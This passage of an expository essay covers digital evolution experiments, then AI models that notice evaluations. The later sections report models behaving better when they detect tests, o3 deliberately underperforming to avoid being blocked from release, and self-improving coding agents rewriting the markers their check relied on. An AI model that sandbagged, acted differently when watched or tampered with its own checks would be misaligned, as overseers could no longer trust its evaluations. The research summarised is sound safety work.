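Here n is the number of small steps up the fragile peak, ε is how much lower the robust peak is, and κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the critical size is about 47 programs for two steps and about 185 for five. If the robust peak is much lower than the fragile one, the critical size shrinks, and only very small populations settle on the robust peak.

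A control experiment supports this explanation. When LaBar and Adami prevented all harmful mutations, small populations easily kept small improvements. They evolved genotypes for which more of the possible mutations were slightly harmful (19% instead of 11%). In the later drift test, these genotypes lost 5% of their fitness, almost as much as those from large populations.

Some lineages became more robust even though their offspring were more likely to die of a mutation. In 22 of the small populations, but only 4 of the large ones, a beneficial mutation spread that also halved the share of later mutations that were harmful but survivable. Each of these beneficial mutations made lethal mutations more common, by 72% on average. The extra deaths didn't weaken the lineage because dead programs can't pass on their damage. LaBar and Adami doubt that these deaths are essential to robustness, and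 expect that small populations could also evolve to make slightly harmful mutations harmless if the platform allows it.

### Programs that destroy themselves

The programs in these lineages die by accident. In other Avida experiments, programs evolved to run an instruction that kills them.

The biological puzzle behind these experiments is why many single-celled organisms have a form of programmed cell death, in which a cell destroys itself through its own internal processes. This is easy to explain in an animal, because the death of one cell can help the rest of the body, but a bacterium has only one cell. *Programmed cell death can increase the efficacy of microbial bet hedging* reviews a group of explanations in which the death helps nearby relatives, for instance by removing a damaged or infected cell. *On the paradigm of altruistic suicide in the unicellular world* argues for keeping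 open another possibility, that such deaths are a harmful by-product of selection on functions that help cells survive.

Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, tested whether self-sacrifice can evolve solely because it helps relatives. They switched off all Avida's rewards for logic operations and fixed program length at 100 instructions. They also added a self-destruct instruction, which the ancestor didn't have but mutation could introduce. A program that ran it had a 5% chance of dying.

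When a program sacrifices itself, its death affects programs up to two cells away on the grid. In one version, relatives' offspring get five times as much processor time. In the other, non-relatives' offspring have their processor time cut to a fifth. By default, two programs count as relatives if at most 3 of their 100 instructions differ. Avida makes this comparison itself, without error, so the programs don't have to evolve a way of recognising relatives.

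Each version had 30 runs of about 2,000 generations, plus matching control runs in which a program died without any effect on its neighbours.

| What the death does | Programs that ran the instruction |
|---|---|
| Helps nearby relatives | 12.52% |
| Harms nearby non-relatives | 7.11% |
| Nothing (control for either version) | 0.09% |

If each of the 12.52% ran the instruction once, about 1 program in 160 would die of it. In the controls, mutation also kept introducing the instruction, but selection kept removing it. The controls differed only in the instruction's effect on neighbours, so that effect must be what made the instruction spread.

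The researchers built the self-destruct instruction and decided what it does. Only its use evolved, even though using it never benefits the program that dies.

### Who counts as a relative

Vostinar and colleagues also varied how many differences two programs could have and still count as relatives.

| Differences allowed | Death helps relatives | Death harms non-relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
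| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 (everyone is a relative) | 0.05% | 0.09% |

(The 10.32% is the figure they give in this comparison. For the same setting in the main experiment, they report 12.52%.)

When a program's death helps its relatives, an intermediate limit on how many differences they can have from it works best. When only exact copies could benefit, each death early in the runs helped about 7 neighbours, compared with about 20 when three differences were allowed. But if every neighbour can benefit, the help also goes to programs that don't have the self-destruct instruction. Biologists call these programs cheaters because they benefit from the sacrifice but never make it themselves. Later in the runs, about 18 of the neighbours that benefited from each death were cheaters when there was no limit, compared with about 5 when the limit was three.

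When death harms non-relatives, there is no such trade-off. With a strict limit, the death harms more neighbours, including cheaters. If every neighbour is a relative, the death harms none of them and achieves nothing.

Self-destruction therefore spread only under fairly specific conditions: the effect on neighbours was large, relatives lived close by because offspring land in neighbouring cells, and the rules accurately separated relatives from others. The experiment shows that helping relatives can be enough for programmed death to evolve. It doesn't show that programmed death evolved this way in bacteria, and Vostinar and colleagues don't rule out the alternatives.

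### Hamilton's rule

This is kin selection at work. The instruction, like a gene in nature, spreads because the relatives it helps are likely to carry it too. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a condition for when this happens, which Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, sets out as follows:

rb > c

The cost c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit b is the number of extra offspring the recipients have. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely a recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is 1 for exact copies and 0 for programs no more alike than average.

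Suppose a program would have left two more offspring if it hadn't destroyed itself, so c = 2. Its death lets 20 neighbours leave an average of 0.3 extra offspring each, so b = 6. If r is 0.5, then rb is 3, which is more than c, and self-destruction spreads. It disappears if r is 0.25, because rb is then 1.5. With these numbers, self-destruction spreads only when r is above c/b, or one third.

The rule is hard to test in nature because nobody can measure b and c properly. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set these values themselves. They evolved simulated robots that worked in groups of eight and pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward worth c or split a reward worth b equally among the other seven. The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with different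 mixtures of clones.

The researchers tested five values of r with five values of c/b, running 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items, as they had at the start. These robots had a network of just 33 connections and could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so kin selection doesn't need sophisticated reasoning.

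Waibel and colleagues designed the rewards so that they simply add up, and biologists agree that Hamilton's rule works in that case. They have long disagreed about how far it applies beyond that. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that one can always choose b and c after the fact to make the rule hold, but that the resulting numbers may mean very little. For example, a single b can't describe help that has a different effect in large amounts than in small ones, so van Veelen adds further terms to the rule.

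### Explosions that depend on the neighbours

An experiment with exploding Avida programs shows why one fixed benefit may not be enough. In *More Bang For Your Buck*, Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014) modelled the experiment on strains of *E. coli* that burst and release a toxin, which kills nearby bacteria except for resistant relatives. An earlier Avida study had found that programs can evolve to explode like this, mostly when relatives live close together.

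Johnson and colleagues made two instructions available through mutation. One checks whether the share of surrounding cells containing relatives is below a threshold the program sets. The other can use the result and, if the share is below the threshold, gives the program a 5% chance of exploding and killing the non-relatives around it.

Both instructions spread. By the end, a typical program ran the exploding instruction twice in its life, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that does nothing. The threshold settled at about 92%, so a program surrounded entirely by relatives would not explode. Programs that could check their surroundings exploded about half as often as those that could not (a median of 0.35 explosions per program versus 0.75), and each of their explosions killed more rivals (an average of 2.0 versus 1.2).

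The researchers then wrote one program of each kind by hand and let the two lineages compete. The lineage that checked first won all 30 contests when each lineage started with half the population, but it died out in all 30 when it started with 5%.

A lineage's starting share affects whether it wins, which should not happen if r, b and c were constants. The likely reason is that each explosion kills members of the other lineage, so the more numerous lineage sets off more explosions and does more damage. A better strategy for self-destruction can therefore lose to a worse one that is already common.

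### What selection preserves

Evolution can produce individuals that don't preserve themselves, even though such individuals would seem to die out. The self-destructing programs evolved by ordinary natural selection from an ancestor that could not destroy itself, and they became common because some of them died.

In the controls, where a program's death helped no other program, self-destruction stayed almost absent. The assumption is therefore partly right. Selection favours individuals that stay alive if staying alive leads to more copies, which is probably the usual case, but it no longer favours survival when something else produces more copies.

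The pattern that persists is a feature of the code passed from parent to offspring, and it can be smaller than a whole genotype. In the self-destruction experiments, it can be a single instruction that spreads through programs that differ elsewhere. Vostinar and colleagues similarly cite Richard Dawkins's argument that an altruistic trait succeeds if it increases the number of copies of itself.

In survival of the flattest, the pattern that persists is broader than a single genotype. At two mutations per copy, only about 14% of offspring are exact copies of their parent (exp(−2) ≈ 0.135), but 45% of the robust type's offspring work. Most of its working offspring therefore have a different sequence from their parent. After a few dozen generations, the lineage may contain hardly any programs that match the founder, but it keeps the ability to copy at a certain speed and to continue doing so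 after most mutations. Ofria and colleagues describe selection at high mutation rates as acting on groups of equivalent genotypes instead of on individuals.

### Tolerating damage and resisting change

"Robustness" could mean that a program tolerates mutations or that it defends itself against them, and the growth formula helps to separate the two. A program that tolerates mutations still works after one occurs, so it has a high v. A program that defends itself would have a low U, because it prevents mutations or repairs them before they reach its offspring.

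Raising v and lowering U can have exactly the same effect on growth. At U = 2 and v = 0.2, the fast type's growth is 0.30. Raising v to 0.6 increases it to 0.67, and so does halving U to 1 while leaving v at 0.2. The two changes therefore can't be distinguished by counting working offspring alone.

The difference would be visible in the code, since 14% of offspring are still exact copies with the higher v, compared with 37% with the lower U. A tolerant lineage changes as fast as before, but more of the changes survive, so over many generations it may be easier to alter than a fragile one. Ofria and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, selection for tolerance indirectly helps a lineage evolve.

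The robust programs in these Avida experiments only tolerate mutations. They contain no code that detects or responds to them. Similarly, Core War warriors with many processes keep running after a bomb kills some of those processes, but they don't prevent the bomb from landing.

This partly results from how the experimenters set up the platform. They fixed the mutation rate, and LaBar and Adami note that their programs had no general error-correction mechanism, although an experimenter could let mutation rates evolve. Programs that can't lower U can respond to selection only by raising v, or by becoming shorter where the rules allow it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that tolerance evolves under high mutation, but they provide almost none about whether resistance would evolve if programs had the means.

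## Programs that behave differently when tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to know how much of a program's success at high mutation rates comes from tolerating mutations. Programs can also succeed at these rates by copying themselves faster, using processor time they earn by performing logic operations. To study tolerance separately, Ofria tried to stop copying speed from improving by setting up a test to remove every mutant that was faster than its parent, but the programs evolved a way around the test.

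*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) includes this story among 32 anecdotes from researchers about their own experiments. It doesn't give the number of runs, the speeds or any of the evolved code. The case is therefore good evidence that such behaviour can evolve, but not of how often it does.

### Stopping for the test

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest.

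Copying speeds stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually traced the rise to the numbers Avida gives programs as input for their logic operations. These numbers were random in the main environment but the same every time in the test environment. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. The test measured their speed as zero, which is not faster than the parent's, so the system let them stay. In the main environment, they received other numbers and copied themselves at full speed.

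Lehman and colleagues write that the programs evolved to "recognize" the inputs and were in effect "playing dead". A conditional instruction is enough to produce this behaviour, without any representation of a test or an experimenter. Suppose a program combines its inputs and runs its copy loop only if the result is not zero. If the test's numbers give zero and most other numbers don't, the program will copy itself on most inputs but not in the test.

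An instruction that stops a program during the test has little effect on the program's success until a second mutation makes the program faster. The test would normally remove the faster mutant, but it can't detect the extra speed if the program has stopped. The stopping instruction therefore probably evolved before the extra speed or together with it.

Ofria could have deleted every mutant that scored zero, since a program that really can't copy itself leaves no descendants anyway. This would have removed the programs that stopped when tested, but others could still have evolved to skip only the operation that made them faster, and so copy themselves at their parent's speed during the test.

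These programs changed only their own behavior during the test. They did not alter its code or measurements, so they did not tamper with it.

### Passing by luck

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test random inputs with the same distribution as in the main environment, so that programs could no longer use their inputs to tell the two apart. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Programs now performed the operations that made them faster only some of the time, depending on the random inputs, so some passed the test by luck.

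For example, suppose a parent copies itself at speed 1. Its mutant offspring can perform an operation that doubles this speed, but does so for only half of the possible inputs. The mutant therefore has a 50% chance of not performing the operation during the test. If it doesn't, it appears no faster than its parent and stays in the population, where it spends half its time at speed 1 and half at speed 2, for an average speed of 1.5.

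This looks like a bad bargain, because a lineage that grows 1.5 times as fast but loses half its offspring ends up with a growth rate of 0.75. But the system tested only mutants, so exact copies of a program that had passed were never at risk. If a share m of offspring carry a new mutation, and the test removes half of those, the lineage's growth relative to its parent's is

growth = 1.5 × (1 − m/2)

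| Share of offspring with a new mutation | Relative growth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.13 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

The calculation assumes that the test always compares mutants with the original speed of 1, and that mutations are otherwise equally harmful to both lineages. Under these assumptions, a program that performs the operation half the time has an advantage if fewer than two thirds of its offspring carry a new mutation, which corresponds to fewer than about 1.1 mutations per copy. With a larger reward, it can have an advantage even if every offspring is tested. For example, if the operation multiplies speed by four, the average speed is 2.5, and the growth rate after losing half the offspring is 1.25.

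Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this check applied to programs in the population itself, a program could no longer escape deletion by copying slowly during a separate test.

### A register that reveals the test

The Z80 soup with its polynomial test is a better-documented case. Cicala and colleagues put the test's input, a number from 0 to 15, in a register called D. Before two programs interact, the system sets D to zero. All other registers start with the same values in both situations.

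If D is not zero, the program must be in a test. If D is zero, the program is usually in an interaction, but zero is also one of the 16 possible test inputs. Each full test uses three different inputs, so zero is among them in 3 tests out of 16.

The difference matters because the system penalizes slow computation. A program that copies itself during a test wastes steps, since it has no partner and the system discards whatever the program writes in the empty half of the memory. Copying with LDIR, the block-copy instruction, takes 32 to 46 steps.

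Some lineages evolved to skip the copy during tests. One program that computes n² does this with four bytes that have different meanings depending on where the processor starts reading them.

| Where the processor starts | Bytes it reads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Address 3 | `ED 4B ED B0` | A single instruction loads a number from memory, and no copying takes place |
| Address 4 | `4B`, then `ED B0` | The first instruction sets the length of the copy, and the second, LDIR, copies the program over its partner |

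The processor reaches address 3 first, so it loads the number. The program then does an addition whose result is zero only if D is zero. If D is zero, the processor jumps back to address 4 and makes the copy. Otherwise, the program goes on to compute the square. The program takes about 26 steps on average. Another evolved program has the easier task of doubling a number but takes 55 steps, 46 of them copying itself into the empty half.

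Programs also evolved to halt early in tests but not in interactions. To measure this, Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight penalty levels, including one with no penalty. At the end of each simulation, they selected the programs that gave the right answer for one random input. They ran each program once with that input in D and once with D set to zero, and checked whether it halted.

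In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only in the test. This became more common as the penalty rose, with a rank correlation of 0.21 over the 800 runs. A rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, where 0 means no tendency and 1 means they always do. The relationship is weak, but chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The penalty had a much clearer effect on the average number of steps that programs ran in a test, which fell as the penalty rose (a correlation of −0.61).

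The relationship may be weak partly because a program gains little by treating the two situations differently. At the standard penalty, skipping a 46-step copy raises the chance of an interaction by 0.3 × 46/512, or just under 3 percentage points. Halting soon after finding the answer, instead of running to the 512-step limit, raises it by almost 30 points. A program can get most of that benefit by copying itself, computing the answer and halting in both situations.

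### Hiding a trait and saving steps

In both Avida and the Z80 soup, the test differed from ordinary conditions in a way that affected what programs did, and their behaviour in the test affected how many descendants they left. But selection favoured different things in the two systems. Ofria's test removed programs for being fast, so selection favoured programs that were slower in the test than outside it. The Z80 test checked only arithmetic, and the penalty applied to all instructions. A program that copied itself during the test could still pass, so skipping the copy helped by saving steps, not by concealing the program's ability to copy itself.

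An observer who saw only the tests could still wrongly conclude that the Avida programs that stopped were unable to copy themselves. The same is true of the Z80 program that computes squares, except when its input was zero. A test can therefore mislead even if nothing selects for hiding, as long as a behaviour is a disadvantage in the test and useful elsewhere.

Mistakes also did much more harm to programs in Avida. An Avida program that was too fast in a single test was deleted, whereas a Z80 program that mistook a test input of zero for an interaction wasted a few dozen steps.

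Cicala and colleagues could remove the cue by putting a random number in D before each interaction. Programs might then evolve to use another difference, such as the empty second half of the memory. Removing the penalty for long computations would instead remove the advantage of skipping the copy.

### AI models that notice tests

AI developers face a related problem. Before releasing a model, they often put it in invented situations to see whether it does something harmful, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by looking for mentions of a test in the model's answers or in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

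The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined models from late 2025 in scenarios that gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

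The models were much worse at telling simulated from real coding work when the tasks were ordinary. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the scenarios were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an unrealistic user, from clues in the task itself.

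Counting how often models mention being tested can underestimate how often they can recognize a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being aware of one in only 2.3% of interactions.

Later models more often notice that they may be in a test, which makes apparent improvements harder to interpret. The institute gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges in which they could attack people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). More recent Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and made far fewer attacks, or none. Järviniemi and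 colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment and how much from noticing the test.

### Does noticing change what a model does?

A direct way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to change only what it is told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and these figures come from a single task.

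In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models hiding bad behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

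These results don't necessarily conflict. The line peralice added gave the model some information about what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked more like a description of the test's purpose than a bare announcement. The models and tasks also differed.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied where this kind of reasoning comes from by following the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. This part of the training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They suggest that reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored may be broadly useful for getting high scores. In real use, they found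 such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled.

One of their tests closely resembles Ofria's. They told the model that scoring above a certain level on a set of questions would prevent its release, and in a second version, that scoring below that level would. During training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. In that version, the finished o3 deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of cases.

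### A cue, a consequence and an explanation

In both Ofria's experiment and the o3 test, a high score had an unwelcome consequence, and there were signs that a test was taking place. But the Avida programs could evolve their response only because the test had removed many of their relatives. Each program inherited a fixed reaction to particular numbers, and that reaction stopped being useful when Ofria changed the numbers. Training had not selected o3 for its response to this test. The model read a description of the test and could reason about what would follow from a high score.

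A model can therefore respond to a test that neither it nor any earlier model has encountered, but it can also misunderstand the test. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose for the test had some of the largest gaps in behavior between tests and real use. An Avida program can react to the wrong input, but it can't form a mistaken belief about what the experimenter wants to measure.

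Developers can copy Ofria's first repair by making tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. This reduces clues in the environment, but a test for sabotage still has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, and that alone may reveal the test. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if similar tasks also come up in real use, because the model would then be just as suspicious there.

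Ofria's final repair is harder to copy. He could let programs run in the real population and delete the fast ones as they appeared, because an unusually fast program did no harm outside his experiment. A developer who waits for a model to misbehave in real use may discover the problem only after it has done damage.

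## Exploiting the score and the machine

Ofria's programs passed a test without altering it. Other evolved programs scored well because the score measured the wrong thing or the simulator had a bug, and one deleted the correct answers. Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases. In most of these cases, the experimenter's algorithm copies the programs, so a program leaves descendants only if it scores well.

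### Loopholes in the score

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. The user writes a set of tests, and versions of the software that pass more tests get more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. It would have failed a test that checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

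In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, to guard against programs that never stop computing. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because a sleeping program does no computation.

These loopholes are often easier to reach than the intended solution. A correct sort needs many instructions that work together, while returning an empty list takes almost none.

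Closing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The new score produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot upward, and they scored almost ten times better without jumping.

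Similar exploits occur when a language model makes the mutations, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using that system, describes a program that created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. Before each experiment started, a second model checked it for known loopholes, but new ones still commonly appeared.

### Deleting the answers

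One GenProg experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they still didn't work. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if the files were missing.

This is tampering with the test, but selection probably had little to do with it. The program's peers also got perfect scores, so deleting the files gave it little or no advantage over them. A single accidental deletion was enough to make the test useless for the whole population. The case is better evidence of a badly protected test than of any tendency to evolve sabotage.

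### Errors in simulated physics

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Those bred to swim exploited an error in how the simulator calculated motion. The simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed and force as constant during each step.

A weight on a spring shows how this can create energy. If the weight is at position x with velocity v, one step of length h changes these to

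x + hv and v − hω²x

where ω is larger for faster oscillations. The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and putting the new values into this expression shows that every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)². If hω is 0.01, the weight gains 1% in 100 steps. If hω is 0.2, it ends up with about 50 times the energy it started with.

In Sims's simulation, fast movements gained far more energy than slow ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the extra energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

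Lehman and colleagues describe several other flaws of this kind.

| Task | Flaw | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping | An error in how Sims's simulator handled collisions between body parts | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together and shot into the air |
| Moving across the ground | The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells | Small bodies that sank into the ground between steps and vibrated along as the simulator pushed them out |
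| Braking an aircraft on a carrier | Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero | Controllers that applied an enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as none |
| Getting past walls in a video game | A bug in the game's engine | A wiggle that carried robots straight up the walls |

Sims (1994) overstated the case in writing that evolving creatures "will inevitably" discover and exploit any bugs in a simulation, because a population can exploit a bug only if mutation happens to produce a variant that uses it and scores better. Nobody knows how many bugs these populations missed.

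### Crashing the opponent

In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that played such a move immediately, because doing so won many games.

The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A board a million squares long on each side has a trillion squares, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. The network ended its rivals' execution using only legal moves, without changing their code.

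### Did persistence play any part?

In most of these cases a program gained nothing by running longer, because the experimenter's algorithm ran each program, scored it and copied it if the score was good. GenProg's sleeping programs did keep running, but they got round the limit on processor time by using none. The tic-tac-toe player had to outlast its rivals, as Core War programs do, but only because a crash counted as a loss.

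An evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert earned points by getting an enemy to jump off the platform with it, which killed the enemy. Because of a bug, the game didn't count the player's own fall as a lost life, so the player could stay in the game and repeat this for more points until the game reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

One Avida experiment let the mutation rate evolve. The experimenters expected this to improve the results, but the populations evolved to switch mutation off. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage without them does better in the short run, though it can no longer adapt. Switching mutation off was neither a bug nor tampering, because the experimenters had allowed the rate to evolve. The robust Avida programs described earlier could tolerate mutations but not prevent them, because the experimenters had fixed the rate.

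### What the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts, and most of the mechanisms are easy to follow, so there is little reason to doubt that these exploits happened.

The 32 stories don't show how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Choosing stories for their surprise makes exploits look more common than they are, but researchers usually fix such problems and leave them out of their papers, which makes exploits look rarer. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common. They may well be right, but confirming it would take other evidence, such as the survey of researchers they suggest.

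### An agent that removed the markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving programs are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model and runs its tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and let the agents rewrite the harness.

The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its code accordingly. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 iterations, performance on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

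In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the agents to fix a fault in how the model used tools. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, for example reporting that tests had passed when it had never run them. To detect this, the harness put special markers in its record of every real tool call. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Agents could score up to 2 for preventing these imitations.

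One agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool calls, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check now searched for markers that the harness no longer used. The next best agent scored 1.67 without any such trick.

This was tampering with the test. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, but the check relied on markers in code that the agents could edit. When the researchers left the checking code visible, agents exploited the score more often. It is unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check. A comment in the modified code describes the change only as a switch to a structured format.

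Whatever the reason for the edit, it raised the agent's chance of becoming a parent, and any descendants would inherit it. Selection therefore tends to keep such an edit in a lineage. The experiment did not reward agents for keeping themselves running.

### Measuring how often it happens

Later work provides some of the rates that the anecdotes lack. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to examine published records from several systems. The model flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those of a successor, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), whose agents can also rewrite the code that generates their future modifications. The figure for AFlow, which searches for better workflows, was 18.3%.

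These figures are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues first tested it on edits they had planted, and it found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. One iteration can include many edits. If each of ten harmless edits had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. The true chance may be lower, because the planted harmless edits resembled tampering more than ordinary edits do.

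Their definition of tampering is also broad. It covers incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit helped the agent. The percentages therefore include ordinary mistakes as well as cheating.

The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 suspect edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in its successor, including some from the first ten iterations. An inherited edit stays until a later one removes it, so this persistence doesn't show that the edits raised scores.

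*SpecBench* (2026) reports a measure based on programs' results instead of their code. Agents revised programs using a score they could see, and the researchers tested the programs on more realistic tasks. The visible score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of attempts on KernelBench, which asks for faster code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which uses programming-contest problems. This measure can include programs that fit the visible tests too closely, as well as deliberate tricks.

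Exploits can become less common as agents rewrite themselves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system whose agents work towards a visible score but survive only if they improve a hidden one. On kernel problems not used for selection, the number of cases in which the agent exploited the score fell from 21 of 38 (55%) to 12 (32%) over one run. The comparison covers a single lineage, so it can't show that the hidden score caused the fall.

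The final agent in that run had also changed part of its own evaluation. One task's scoring script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Unlike the removal of the markers, the patch made the test more accurate.

### Why Tierra's programs could not reach the host

The GenProg program could delete its target files because it ran as an ordinary program on a real computer. Tierra's programs had no way to do this because Ray confined them to a virtual computer. He did so mainly to avoid creating viruses, but also because a virtual computer can move to new hardware when the old machine becomes obsolete.

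Tierra's language confines its programs. Its 32 instructions let a program calculate in its registers, copy instructions within the soup, move its pointer, reserve memory and divide. None of them opens a file or uses a network. Each instruction is five bits long, and the 32 instructions use every five-bit pattern, so a mutation can only turn one instruction into another of the 32. Parasites and hyper-parasites evolved new ways to combine these instructions, but no combination can operate on the host computer's files.

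Tierra saves successful genotypes to disk, where they stay inactive because the host doesn't run them.

Ray estimated that a single machine large enough for Tierra would cost 300 million dollars, so he later planned to spread it across thousands of volunteers' computers. According to the California Academy of Sciences, these would form a virtual network inside the real one, again with its own language to stop programs from escaping.

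The argument assumes that the simulator works as designed. If a bug allowed programs to write outside the soup, a mutation might produce one that did, much as Sims's creatures evolved to use errors in simulated physics. But most such writes would probably crash the simulator, and selection would favour one only if it led to more copies of the program. Neither Ray nor Lehman and colleagues report an escape.

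Evolution on real hardware can use physical properties that aren't part of any instruction set. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. When he disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit worked less well, apparently because those parts had been affecting it electromagnetically.

### Agents with files, networks and tools

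AI agents usually need the access that Ray withheld. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that such agents can write and run code, browse the web and interact with the outside world. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had one tool for editing files and another for running commands in Bash, a standard command line. A Bash command can delete a file, start another program or send data over a network, if the computer allows it.

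Zhang and colleagues therefore had to impose limits from outside. They ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, from which the agents could not modify the host. Tierra has no instruction to delete a file, but an agent in a sandbox can issue that command, so the sandbox has to contain its effects.

The sandbox could not protect the markers because they were in the code inside it that the agents had to be able to edit to improve themselves. Isolating an agent from the host therefore doesn't stop it from tampering with its test. To prevent that, the experimenter also has to put everything the score depends on outside the agent's reach.

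## Language-model agents in artificial worlds

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing by running longer. Since 2025, several groups have put language-model agents into worlds modelled on artificial life, where an agent stops when its energy or money runs out. Unlike a Tierra program, a language model can describe its own end in advance and reason about how to avoid it, so it could in principle aim to survive.

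These models learned from a vast amount of human writing about survival, and their prompts describe energy and death, so an agent that fights for energy may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. The experiments vary a lot in how well they deal with this objection.

### Energy and death on a grid

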